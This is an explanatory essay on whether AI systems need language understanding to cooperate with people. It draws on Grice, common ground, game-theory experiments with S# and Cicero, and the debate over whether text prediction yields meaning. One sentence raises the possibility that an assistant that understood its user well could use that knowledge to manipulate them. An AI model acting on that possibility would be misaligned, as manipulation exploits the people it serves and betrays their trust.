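# Language understanding and human–AI cooperation: what it takes for a system to grasp another party's intentions

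## The claim and the terms it uses

Cooperative AI is a branch of AI research that studies how people and machines can work together for mutual benefit. It covers AI systems that cooperate with one another, AI systems that cooperate with people, and tools such as machine translation that help people cooperate among themselves. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues for treating these as one field with its own vocabulary. One of the field's claims is that people and AI systems can cooperate well only if the systems understand what people say, including the beliefs, preferences and goals behind the words.

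Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel made a compact version of the claim in "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground" (*Nature*, 2021). They wrote that cooperation between AI and humans requires advances in understanding natural language, learning people's preferences, and making machine reasoning accessible to people. The last of these is about people understanding the machine. The article was a commentary that argued for a research programme and reported no experiment. Its motive, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), was that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people every day but had little understanding of them. The six authors also thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge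 as a by-product of other AI research.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the commentary in the Alignment Newsletter, liked its aims but was less sure of its approach. For cooperation between AI systems, the commentary favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Shah could imagine getting better results by training a large language model on text, then adjusting it with human judgements. Developers now build AI assistants in roughly that way.

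### A request about old drafts

Suppose a user tells an AI office assistant, "Clear out the old drafts before Priya's meeting." The assistant can read the user's files and calendar, and it can delete things. The user believes the final version of the document is in another folder, but the only copy is among the drafts. One of the older drafts has signed comments that the user would want to keep but hasn't thought to mention. The user is tidying up because they want the meeting to go well.

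An assistant that simply emptied the folder would have followed the instruction, and the user would walk into the meeting with no document.

The sentence is an utterance, and the assistant has to interpret it. "Clear out" might mean delete or move to an archive, and the assistant has to work out which files count as "old". The idea that the final version is somewhere else is a false belief. The wish to keep the signed comments is a preference. The user's goal is for the meeting to go well, and it becomes a shared goal if the user and the assistant are each committed to reaching it together and each knows that the other is. An assistant can get some of these right and others wrong. It could parse the sentence correctly and miss the false belief, or notice the false belief, since it can see both folders, and still delete the comments.

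Cooperation means acting together, or adjusting to each other, so that the parties end up better off than they would have been separately. Dafoe and colleagues describe this as agents improving their joint welfare. It is doubtful that an office assistant has any welfare to improve, and they treat its relationship with the user as a special case, in which the user's wishes take priority and an assistant that works as intended has no competing interest. They call this "vertical" coordination and see their field as mainly concerned with "horizontal" problems, where several parties' preferences all count. The drafts case is therefore easy as far as motives go, but it is still hard because parties who want exactly the same thing can fail when they don't know enough about each other.

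### Beliefs, preferences and intentions

A belief is what a party takes to be true, whether or not it is. A preference is how a party ranks possible outcomes, including outcomes it has never mentioned. Dafoe and colleagues point out that people probably cannot completely state their preferences about broad matters, and may not even have full conscious access to them. A preference can also go unmentioned for a simpler reason, as when the user with the drafts forgot about the comments.

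An intention is what a party is trying to bring about and how it plans to do so. The entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. The user intends to have a tidy folder by the time of the meeting, types the request with the further intention of being ready for Priya, and types it intentionally, not by accident. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. The user's plan fixes the deadline and the rough result but leaves open which files to handle, in what order, and whether to keep a backup. That the plan is partial matters for an assistant, because whoever carries out the request fills those gaps and can do so in a way that wrecks the plan.

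A communicative intention is narrower. It is what a speaker wants the hearer to believe or do by recognising that the speaker wants it. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. According to the chapter *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, Grice held that to mean something is to have a special intention directed at the hearer. He sometimes called this intention reflexive, because the speaker also intends the hearer to recognise it. The user wants the assistant to clear the drafts because it recognises that the user wants this. If the user had instead set up a rule that deletes files after 90 days, the same files might have been deleted without anyone communicating anything.

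On this definition, the user's goal of a successful meeting is at most a marginal part of the communicative intention, because the user isn't trying to tell the assistant that they want the meeting to go well. An assistant could therefore understand everything the user meant to convey and still miss what the user was trying to achieve.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, preferences and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. In *Theory of Mind*, Wellman (2024) gives the everyday example of someone who sees a woman searching through her purse and thinks that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there. The standard test for children uses a false belief. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, somebody moves the toy to a cupboard, and the child has to predict where Jill will look. Younger children consistently pick the cupboard,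 where the toy really is. The user's missing file has the same structure. An assistant with theory of mind would predict that the user will open the other folder just before the meeting and find nothing there.

People develop this ability one part at a time. Wellman reports that preschoolers in North America and Europe first grasp that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, and finally that someone can believe something false. Children in China, Japan and Singapore grasp ignorance before differing beliefs. Apes and monkeys understand what others want and whether they know something, but it remains doubtful that they understand false beliefs. Machines need not follow the same order, but these findings are a good reason to test each part separately and to distrust a single verdict on whether a system "has"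 theory of mind.

The definition of "understanding" shouldn't settle the argument in advance. Dafoe and colleagues say that an agent understands when it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, the behaviour of others, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. They deliberately include predictions that are only implicit in how an agent has adapted. By that standard, the assistant understands the user's mistake if it reliably responds to it appropriately, regardless of the internal process that produces the response.

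### Common ground

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation both accept and take each other to accept. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to Grice's William James lectures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) uses an example to distinguish common ground from information that two people happen to have. Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow by emailing each of them separately or by writing to both at once. Both men know the same fact either way, but it is common ground between them only after the joint email.

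Something similar can happen in the office. Priya moves the meeting to Tuesday, the user hears it from Priya, and the assistant finds it in the calendar. Both now have the right date, but the user doesn't know that the assistant has it, and may send an unnecessary message explaining the change or, worse, wait for a reminder to fix the deadline.

Spelling out "take each other to accept" is harder than it looks. One definition goes up in levels: each party has the information, each has the information that each has it, and so on without end. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, counts what this would demand of a mind. For two people, the first four levels alone come to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 separate propositions, and for a group of ten the total passes 11,000. Nobody checks those. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a finite alternative in 1969, which rests common ground on some piece of evidence,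 the basis. A proposition is common ground for a group if

1. each member has the information that the basis holds,
2. the basis indicates to each member that every member has that information, and
3. the basis indicates to each member that the proposition is true.

A line in the chat window such as "the meeting is on Tuesday now" can serve as a basis for common ground. The user and the assistant both have the line, its place in their conversation indicates to each that the other has it too, and it gives the day of the meeting. These three conditions replace the endless series in which each knows the day, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

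The false belief about the final version shows how common ground goes wrong. When the user asks the assistant to remove the drafts, the user assumes that a finished document exists outside the folder, and presumably that the assistant accepts this too. The assistant has seen both folders and has no reason to accept it. The user is therefore mistaken about the common ground, and the wording of the request doesn't reveal the mistake.

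Clark doubts that artificial agents can build much common ground with people. Some common ground comes from experiences that particular people have had together, and chatbots lack human biographies. The rest comes from belonging to communities such as dentists or French Canadians, and chatbots belong to almost none. In Clark's example, a nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can discuss leptons as a colleague would. The models of 2026 can, but the physicist may not know that before trying, so part of the difficulty remains for the human. An assistant that can read a year of the user's messages has at least a record of past dealings, which narrows the gap in shared experience but doesn't close it.

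### How developers train a language model

The assistant in the example would today be built around a language model, a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). After "So long and thanks for", for example, the illustrative model in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token from the ones before it in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. To produce text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Predicting well takes more than grammar, because the next word may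 depend on the square root of 4 or on who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. People disagree about whether predicting well amounts to understanding.

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model responded in English with "The small dog crossed the road." Jurafsky and Martin describe three further stages that make models useful. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they give it pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one chosen over the other by a human or another model, and train it to favour the chosen kind. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The "preferences" in preference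 alignment are raters' rankings of sample responses. Training on them may well make a model careful with people's files in general, but they contain nothing about this user's attachment to a particular set of comments.

Developers turn such a model into an agent by letting it call other programs, for instance to search a calendar or delete a file. The model's weights stay fixed while it works. Any specific information about Priya, the meeting or the folder has to come from the text it is given or from what its tools return.

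### What "prerequisite" can mean

The claim that language understanding is a prerequisite for cooperation can mean any of three things, some much more believable than others.

Cooperation is possible without language understanding, so the boldest version of the claim is false. Dafoe and colleagues themselves mention ants that divide labour, sports teams that drill until they move as one, and drivers who kept to one side of the road before any law required it. People can also show a machine what they want through demonstrations, corrections or choices between options. Clark's statement that joint activities are impossible without the right common ground doesn't support the bold claim, because common ground needn't be linguistic. Tennis players, for example, rely on the rules, what both can see of the court, and a commitment to the game they are playing.

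The claim that language understanding is enough for cooperation is also false. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, however well they understand each other and however long they talk. Dafoe and colleagues add that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones, so an assistant that understood its user perfectly could use that knowledge to manipulate them. The *Nature* commentary doesn't claim that language understanding is enough, since it names two other requirements.

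The remaining reading of the commentary, that cooperation is much poorer without language understanding, is the most sensible one. The commentary called for advances, which implies that machines already had some ability and that more would help. The claim is about degree, so it can hold more for some tasks than for others. Scuba divers manage with a small set of hand signs, each with one fixed meaning, which suits their purposes better than a rich but ambiguous language would. Smoke signals carry a few basic messages well but would be hopeless for negotiating a complex contract. Dafoe and colleagues observe that, for moving furniture, "Let's carry this box into the lounge" replaces a long series of instructions about individual movements.

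Language may also matter less directly, as a source of knowledge about minds. Deaf children whose parents can hear miss much of the family's talk about what people think and want. Wellman reports that these children often don't reach theory-of-mind milestones until adolescence, while hearing children reach them before school. This evidence is about children and may not apply directly to machines, but it makes it somewhat more plausible that a system trained mostly on text could learn something about beliefs from that text.

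The user could show the assistant which drafts to delete without using language, by dragging files to the bin one at a time until the assistant learned the pattern. But by then the user would have nearly emptied the folder by hand.

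## Why cooperation needs knowledge of the partner, and when it needs language

An assistant can learn about a user without words, for example by seeing the user drag drafts to the bin. Knowing a partner therefore doesn't always require talking to them, and game theory offers a way to study the two separately. A game consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. Dafoe and colleagues use small games to show what different cooperative abilities are good for. Knowing what the partner wants is enough for cooperation in their one-sided assurance game, but not in the Stag Hunt.

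### The assurance game and the Stag Hunt

Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problems C and D. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. Column wants to work on C, preferably with Row. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row picks D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

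Both do best if both pick C, but Row may worry that Column will pick D. Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column picking C. Picking C then gives Row an expected payoff of p − 0.1(1 − p), or 1.1p − 0.1, and picking D gives 1 − p. So Row should pick C only if p is at least 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. If Row has no idea what Column will do and sets p at 0.5, Row picks D, Column picks C, and they get 0 and 0.5 when they could have had 1 each.

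Column does better by choosing C, which gives 1 or 0.5, than by choosing D, which gives 0 whatever Row does. Once Row knows this and expects Column to act on it, p is close to 1. Nobody has to send a message, since Row could have learned Column's tastes from Column's earlier papers.

Past behaviour can mislead, though. Rohin Shah summarised an example by Jesse Clifton, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other always refuses anything under $4. The refuser may be building a reputation, or may have committed to rejecting unfair splits. The record fits both explanations, however long it gets. But in a one-off game, a player who cared only about reputation would accept $1, while a player with a commitment would refuse it.

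In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Hunting stag gives Row an expected payoff of p − 1.2(1 − p), where p is now the probability that Column hunts stag. Hunting hare always gives 0, so stag is the better choice when p is above 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55, almost the same threshold as before. But Row can't work out p from the payoffs, because Column's best choice depends on what Column expects Row to do, which depends on what Row expects of Column. Both hunting stag is stable, since neither hunter gains by switching alone, but so is both hunting hare. Two hunters could therefore know each other's preferences perfectly and still keep hunting hare.

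Row can help solve this problem by announcing "stag". If Column believes this, Column's best reply is stag, which gives Row a reason to do what Row announced. Dafoe and colleagues call such a message "self-committing". With these payoffs, Row also has no motive to lie, because a hunter who plans to catch hares gets 0 whatever the other does. If hares were easier to catch with the other hunter out of the way, a hare hunter would have a motive to announce "stag" falsely, and Column would have less reason to believe the announcement.

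The hunters in the Stag Hunt can coordinate with one word or a raised arm, provided they have enough common ground to know what it means. The game shows why they need a signal, but it doesn't yet show why they would need a full language such as English.

### What a short list of phrases can do

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested how much a small vocabulary helps a machine cooperate with people. They first compared 25 algorithms for repeated games, in which the same two players meet round after round. S++ performed best overall. It uses a set of ready-made strategies called experts. Some experts follow a particular way of sharing the payoffs, some do the same but punish a partner who deviates, one guards against the worst case, and one is a simple learner.

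S++ chooses among them with an aspiration level, a running estimate of the payoff per round it should be able to get. It considers only experts that could reach that level, follows one of them for m rounds, and then updates the level:

new level = λ^m × old level + (1 − λ^m) × R

R is the average payoff in those m rounds, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the aspiration level moves. Bad results lower it, which brings more modest strategies into consideration.

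S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both players cooperated in under 30% of rounds across four games of at least 50 rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with one another either. A round counted as mutual cooperation if it matched the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone.

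They then added cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't themselves change anyone's payoff. The new version, S#, uses a fixed list of phrases to announce its current plan, threaten, praise, complain or forgive. If the partner proposes a plan with a high enough payoff, S# narrows its choice to experts that fit the plan. It gives less weight to proposals from partners who don't keep to them. *Cooperating with Machines*, a 2017 preprint of the work, lists 19 phrases and notes that the algorithm has no "complex opponent modeling or higher-order theories of mind".

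Over three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played against each other or S# through a screen that hid who the partner was. The three games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the Alternator Game, the players do best by taking turns. With the payoffs in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), one player gets 100 and the other 40, then the reverse, for an average of 70 each.

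Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. The human players had the same fixed list of phrases as S#, so no player was using language freely.

Some other results suggest that talk is less essential. Pairs of machines that couldn't send messages cooperated as often as people who could. Many human players broke their promises, while S# usually did what it had announced, because its announcements came from the strategy it was about to follow. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have done nearly as well as machine pairs that could talk if people had kept their word and stuck with cooperation once they had established it. Oudah and colleagues varied an algorithm's behaviour and its messages separately, and found that polite messages alone weren't enough. The best results came from combining a quick-learning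 strategy with friendly messages that explained the algorithm's behaviour.

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, looked more closely at what people use talk for. In their game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and a matching set earns money. Both players can safely take a modest set every round, or they can alternate taking the valuable squares, which pays more but requires trusting the other player to give them up next time. Ten human pairs played in silence for 15 rounds, and none settled on alternating. Among ten pairs who could talk freely, many did, some from the first round. Players who could talk earned $1.08 each per round, compared with $0.67 for those who played in silence.

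The conversations show why. Some players had to discover that alternating earned more, and others had to negotiate it. One man kept taking the squares until his partner wondered aloud about retaliating and then did so. Everyone who alternated also had to agree on who went first.

Pairs of machines running S# often found the alternating arrangement without any messages. But when Whiting and colleagues put S# in a robot and had it play silently against people, they cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. The robot aimed for the high-payoff arrangement or tried to keep the squares for itself, while the people tended to prefer the safe arrangement, and the two often ended up in conflict. Ten other participants had much the same trouble cooperating when they thought a human was choosing S#'s blocks, so dislike of robots was probably not the main cause.

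Cooperation more than doubled when the robot announced its plans, and also when it only expressed feelings and followed the player's movements with its eyes, although each condition had only about a dozen people. Some of the benefit therefore did not come from information about strategy. Still, the contrast with the silent pairs of machines suggests that talk matters most when partners come to a task with different habits, as a person and a machine often will.

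### Cooperation with little or no language

*Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) reports that 18-month-olds, who had little or no language, readily helped adults reach their goals. In one task, shown in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos*, an adult drops a marker and reaches for it in vain. The child has to understand what the adult is trying to do, but the outstretched arm makes that plain. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reports that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as human infants did, whether or not they got a reward.

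These studies suggest that helping requires a grasp of the other party's goal, but that the helper can grasp it without language. However, the goals in these studies were ones the helper could see. A toddler could not have learned from a gesture towards a cupboard that the adult was wrong about what was inside.

AI researchers also study cooperation in the video game Overcooked, where players prepare meals together in a kitchen they can all see and coordinate through their movements. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few restricted hints. Programs that play the board game Diplomacy can propose alliances and moves to one another in DAIDE, a formal syntax from 2002. These arrangements work because the designers of the game or protocol decided beforehand what players might need to tell each other. Dafoe and colleagues add that cooperation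 among machines may depend on a narrow range of partner strategies, which would make it a poor guide to how the same machines will cooperate with people.

In an experiment with the maze game Gnomes at Night, communication fell between a fixed code and free conversation. Two players take turns moving a single token, each sees only the walls on their own side of the board, and only one of them knows where the treasure is. For their 2024 paper *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu recruited 150 people to play with another person, an agent that could chat, or the same agent without chat. People typed whatever they liked. A language model, GPT-3.5, then reduced each message to one of nine labels: five for moves (including staying put) and four for accepting, rejecting, asking a question or saying nothing relevant.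 A planning program used the label to choose the next move.

The chatting agent and its human partner needed fewer turns than the mute agent and its partner in four of the five rounds. This is decent evidence that exchanging information helps. It is weaker evidence about natural language, since the planner received only nine labels, and the model picked the right one just 74% of the time. The exception was the last round, where a long wall blocked every direct route and two humans did far better than either kind of mixed team. Chen and colleagues suspect that the players needed to agree on a plan several moves ahead, while the nine labels could express only the next step. GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of December 2026, but a better model would have met the same limit if it had to express its understanding through the same nine labels.

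### Cicero's conversations

The best-known test of free language in a game with mixed motives is Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy. Seven players each command a European power and try to win by capturing enough regions called supply centres. They negotiate before submitting their moves, but their promises are not binding. Cicero's strategic component chooses moves, and a language model writes messages in ordinary English to fit them. In an online league against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

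That result measured winning, so it didn't show how much the conversation contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, letting three of the seven copies in each game send messages. Those three used normal English in 60 games, could only get messages about moves through in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the last 60. Messages about moves did best, adding about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, but the 95% interval ran from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect may be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

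Copies of one program need talk least of all partners, as the silent S# pairs showed, so I think it would be wrong to conclude that Cicero's talk is useless.

The games with people are more informative. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, each with two to four human players. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games by chance. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their intended moves before negotiating, so they could detect persuasion when a player made a move that a message had suggested and that the player hadn't planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts.

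Cicero therefore won mainly through strategy, and was a weaker negotiator than the people it beat. Language still helped in a way the win rate doesn't measure, because without English Cicero could hardly have taken part in a league where people expect to talk to each other. An agent that only handled DAIDE would have needed partners who had learned that code.

### Where better understanding does not help

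The payoffs of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma show why understanding and talk don't help there.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If p is the probability that Column cooperates, cooperating gives Row 1.5p − 0.5 and defecting gives 1.5p. Defecting is better by 0.5 whatever p is, so learning about Column's plans can't change Row's best choice. A promise to cooperate isn't self-committing, since Row would profit from breaking it if Column believed it. It would help to have an enforceable commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does.

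Repetition can also help, because a player who defects in one round may be punished in a later one. But if the players know when the game ends, more reasoning can destroy the cooperation that repetition made possible. In a three-round game, both players defect in round three because there is no later round to consider. If each knows that the other will do this, cooperating in round two can't improve what happens in round three, so they defect in round two as well. With one more level of reasoning about each other's reasoning, they also defect in round one. Dafoe and colleagues point out that cooperation can survive if the players' knowledge of each other's knowledge runs out before this reasoning reaches the first round. Crandall and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling their players how many rounds there would be.

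Conflicting interests also undermine communication. A driver in Chicken who hears "I'm going straight" has good reason to pretend not to have heard. In Clifton's proposal for bargaining between AI systems, which Shah also summarised, the systems first talk until they agree on which game they are playing. This gives each system an incentive to misdescribe the game in its own favour, so each must be ready to walk away if the other's description differs too much from its own.

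The Diplomacy games show the same problem with real players. People marked 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies, about 5%, and 45 of their roughly 2,280 messages to other people, about 2%. The recipients caught only five of those 45. People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for humans, even though an automatic check found that Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. The check was crude, since only about half the cases it flagged were real. Cicero's partners understood its English but didn't trust it.

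### What survives of the claim

Even the modest claim that cooperation is much poorer without language holds only where the parties' interests overlap enough for them to believe each other. A cooperating party always needs some basis for expecting the other to do its part, but a visible goal or a shared habit can provide that without language. Language becomes useful when several arrangements would work and the partners would otherwise choose different ones.

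It is less certain whether it has to be natural language. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving the same partners a fixed list of phrases in one condition and free conversation in another. I suspect free language matters most when nobody can list the important messages in advance. A designer could give the office assistant's user buttons for "delete", "archive" and "keep", but would be much less likely to include one for "the final version isn't where you think it is".

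## Whether learning to predict text can yield understanding

An assistant has to handle sentences that its designers didn't anticipate. Language models do this fluently, but much of their ability comes from predicting text. Some linguists and philosophers hold that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what any sentence means. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split about evenly on this question.

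### Grice's three clauses

Much of the dispute goes back to Grice's idea of a communicative intention, which he published in 1957 and later refined. In full, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending

1. that the hearer respond in a certain way, for example by believing or doing something,
2. that the hearer recognise this intention, and
3. that the hearer respond in that way on the basis of recognising it.

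Suppose someone leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. The person who leaves it wants to hide this intention, so clause 2 fails. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of Herod's intentions, so clause 3 fails. If Herod had only told her that John was dead, she would have had to rely on him.

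To understand the request to clear out the old drafts, the assistant has to infer an intention of this kind from the words, which are only evidence of it. Grice's maxims of conversation describe some of what helps a hearer do this.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between form and communicative intentions, which are about things outside language.

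In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. It gradually learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it worked. The octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It might still go undetected if it replies with vague praise, since A will read meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

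The octopus story supports two conclusions. The first is that a system trained on form will fail in unfamiliar situations. This has held up poorly as a prediction about language models. A current model can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, having learned from far more text than two islanders could produce. The second is that the octopus doesn't understand English even when its replies are perfect, and good replies alone can't refute that.

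The argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone depends on the premise that patterns in text hold too little information for a learner to work out how words relate to intentions and to the world. Defining meaning as a relation between form and intention doesn't establish this premise. Nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, so children have to infer them too, although, unlike a system trained only on text, they can see what people are looking at and doing.

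The sceptical view's slogan, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. It describes a system that strings words together according to how likely the combinations are, without reference to meaning. The paper was mostly about the costs and harms of large models, but it also warned that readers supply much of the coherence they find in a model's text, as A does with the octopus's praise.

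### What text reveals about its writers

People write with beliefs and aims, and these leave traces. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes the process as a chain. A writer with beliefs B and desires D forms a communicative intention I, which leads to an utterance U. A language model learns only how probable different utterances are, but that probability depends on the whole chain:

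p(U) = Σ p(U | I) × p(I | B, D) × p(B, D)

The sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could have produced the text. A writer's beliefs usually stay much the same from one sentence to the next, so a model can predict the rest of a document better if it works out something about the writer. If a text begins by arguing that rutabagas are sentient, the model has to predict what else someone who believes that would write.

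Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers. One kind believed the statements in set A, another believed those in set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for articles by authors who believed set A, the network produced statements from that set 89% of the time.

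The experiment shows that a learner can recover a hidden fact about a writer from form alone, which weakens the octopus argument's premise. But the statements weren't about any world, so Bender and Koller could reply that the network learned only which statements occur together, not what they mean.

Andreas also discusses models trained on real text. In a 2017 model of product reviews, a single artificial neuron tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and researchers could change the tone of the reviews the model generated by fixing that neuron's value. In another experiment, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised a model's share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, although the prompt contained none of the relevant facts. Andreas says these models, which date from 2022 or earlier, represented "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions.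 Experiments are needed to determine how much more later models represent.

### Reference through history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) challenges the description of training text as mere form. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trail wouldn't be about anyone. But suppose Luke, a student who has never heard of Peano, reads the same sentence on a web page and texts it to a friend. His message is false, because Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it is still about Peano. This is because the name reached Luke through a chain of uses that goes back to Peano. Luke doesn't need any substantial true beliefs about him.

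The words in a model's training data have the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words may refer even if the model has never had contact with the things they refer to. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the required sense. Belonging might require at least an implicit intention to use words as that community does, and they don't claim to know whether models can have one.

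If they are right, reference is too easy to achieve to be much evidence of understanding. Many people use the word "elm" to refer to elms but can't tell an elm from a beech. Likewise, an assistant could use the word "drafts" to refer to the user's drafts without knowing which ones the user wanted to keep. Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn the relation between words and meanings, and a speaker can use a word to refer to something without having learned much about that relation.

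### Meaning through relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus argument assumes reference is the key to meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" has no possible referent, yet people understand it. They also understand "postage stamp" well enough to recognise stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see, if a country started issuing them. Something is a stamp, roughly, if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. People used those relations in writing, so a learner may be able to recover some of them from text, much as astronomers can infer facts about gravity from the moon's movements.

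*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can closely match the internal representations of a model trained only on text to those of a model trained only on images. This adds some evidence that text preserves information about how things in the world relate to each other, since the match would otherwise be surprising. The octopus has only the representations learned from text, though, and would still struggle to pick out a coconut.

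A structure can also fit more than one subject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, point out that the rule for "and" also describes an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on. Following the rule therefore doesn't show that a system is dealing with statements. Piantadosi and Hill concede that models don't know the goals and desires behind people's words, and the assistant needs to know these things about its user.

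### Training on more than form

Bender and Koller's argument applies to systems that learn from form alone, and they accept that other kinds of data could supply what is missing. Few current assistants learn this way. Developers also train them on human judgements and on problems with checkable answers, and many of the strongest models process images.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière develop this reply in "The vector grounding problem" (2026). They argue that a model's internal state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. Feedback on whether answers are true could select for such states.

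Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that training on human ratings still only teaches a model which tokens should come next. This seems too quick, because a person taking a typed exam also produces only characters, and what they learn depends on what the examiner rewards. This reply is incomplete, however, because human raters may reward answers that only look right.

### Three questions that people run together

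Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions:

- Does a model have intentions of its own?
- Do its words refer to things in the world?
- Can it represent a speaker's intentions?

A machine can produce text that is about something without intending anything or knowing anything about its readers, as a photocopier does when it copies a book. Andreas says that the encyclopedia network as a whole clearly has no communicative intent, since it doesn't hold a single set of beliefs, but it can still infer what kind of author wrote an article.

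Cooperation depends most directly on representing the speaker's intentions. To warn the user that the final version is missing, the office assistant must connect the request with the user's goal and mistaken belief. If the warning arrives in time, the user will rescue the document, whether the words "final version" refer to something on their own or only because the user reads them that way. *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (2023) similarly requires an agent to model how words connect to the intentions they express, as well as its partner's beliefs, desires and intentions.

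The assistant's own intentions matter in a more limited sense. To cooperate, it must reliably do what it says it will do, as in S#'s games with people. If it agrees to keep a backup, for example, it has to keep one. Philosophers can disagree about whether this reliability amounts to an intention, but cooperation doesn't depend on the answer.

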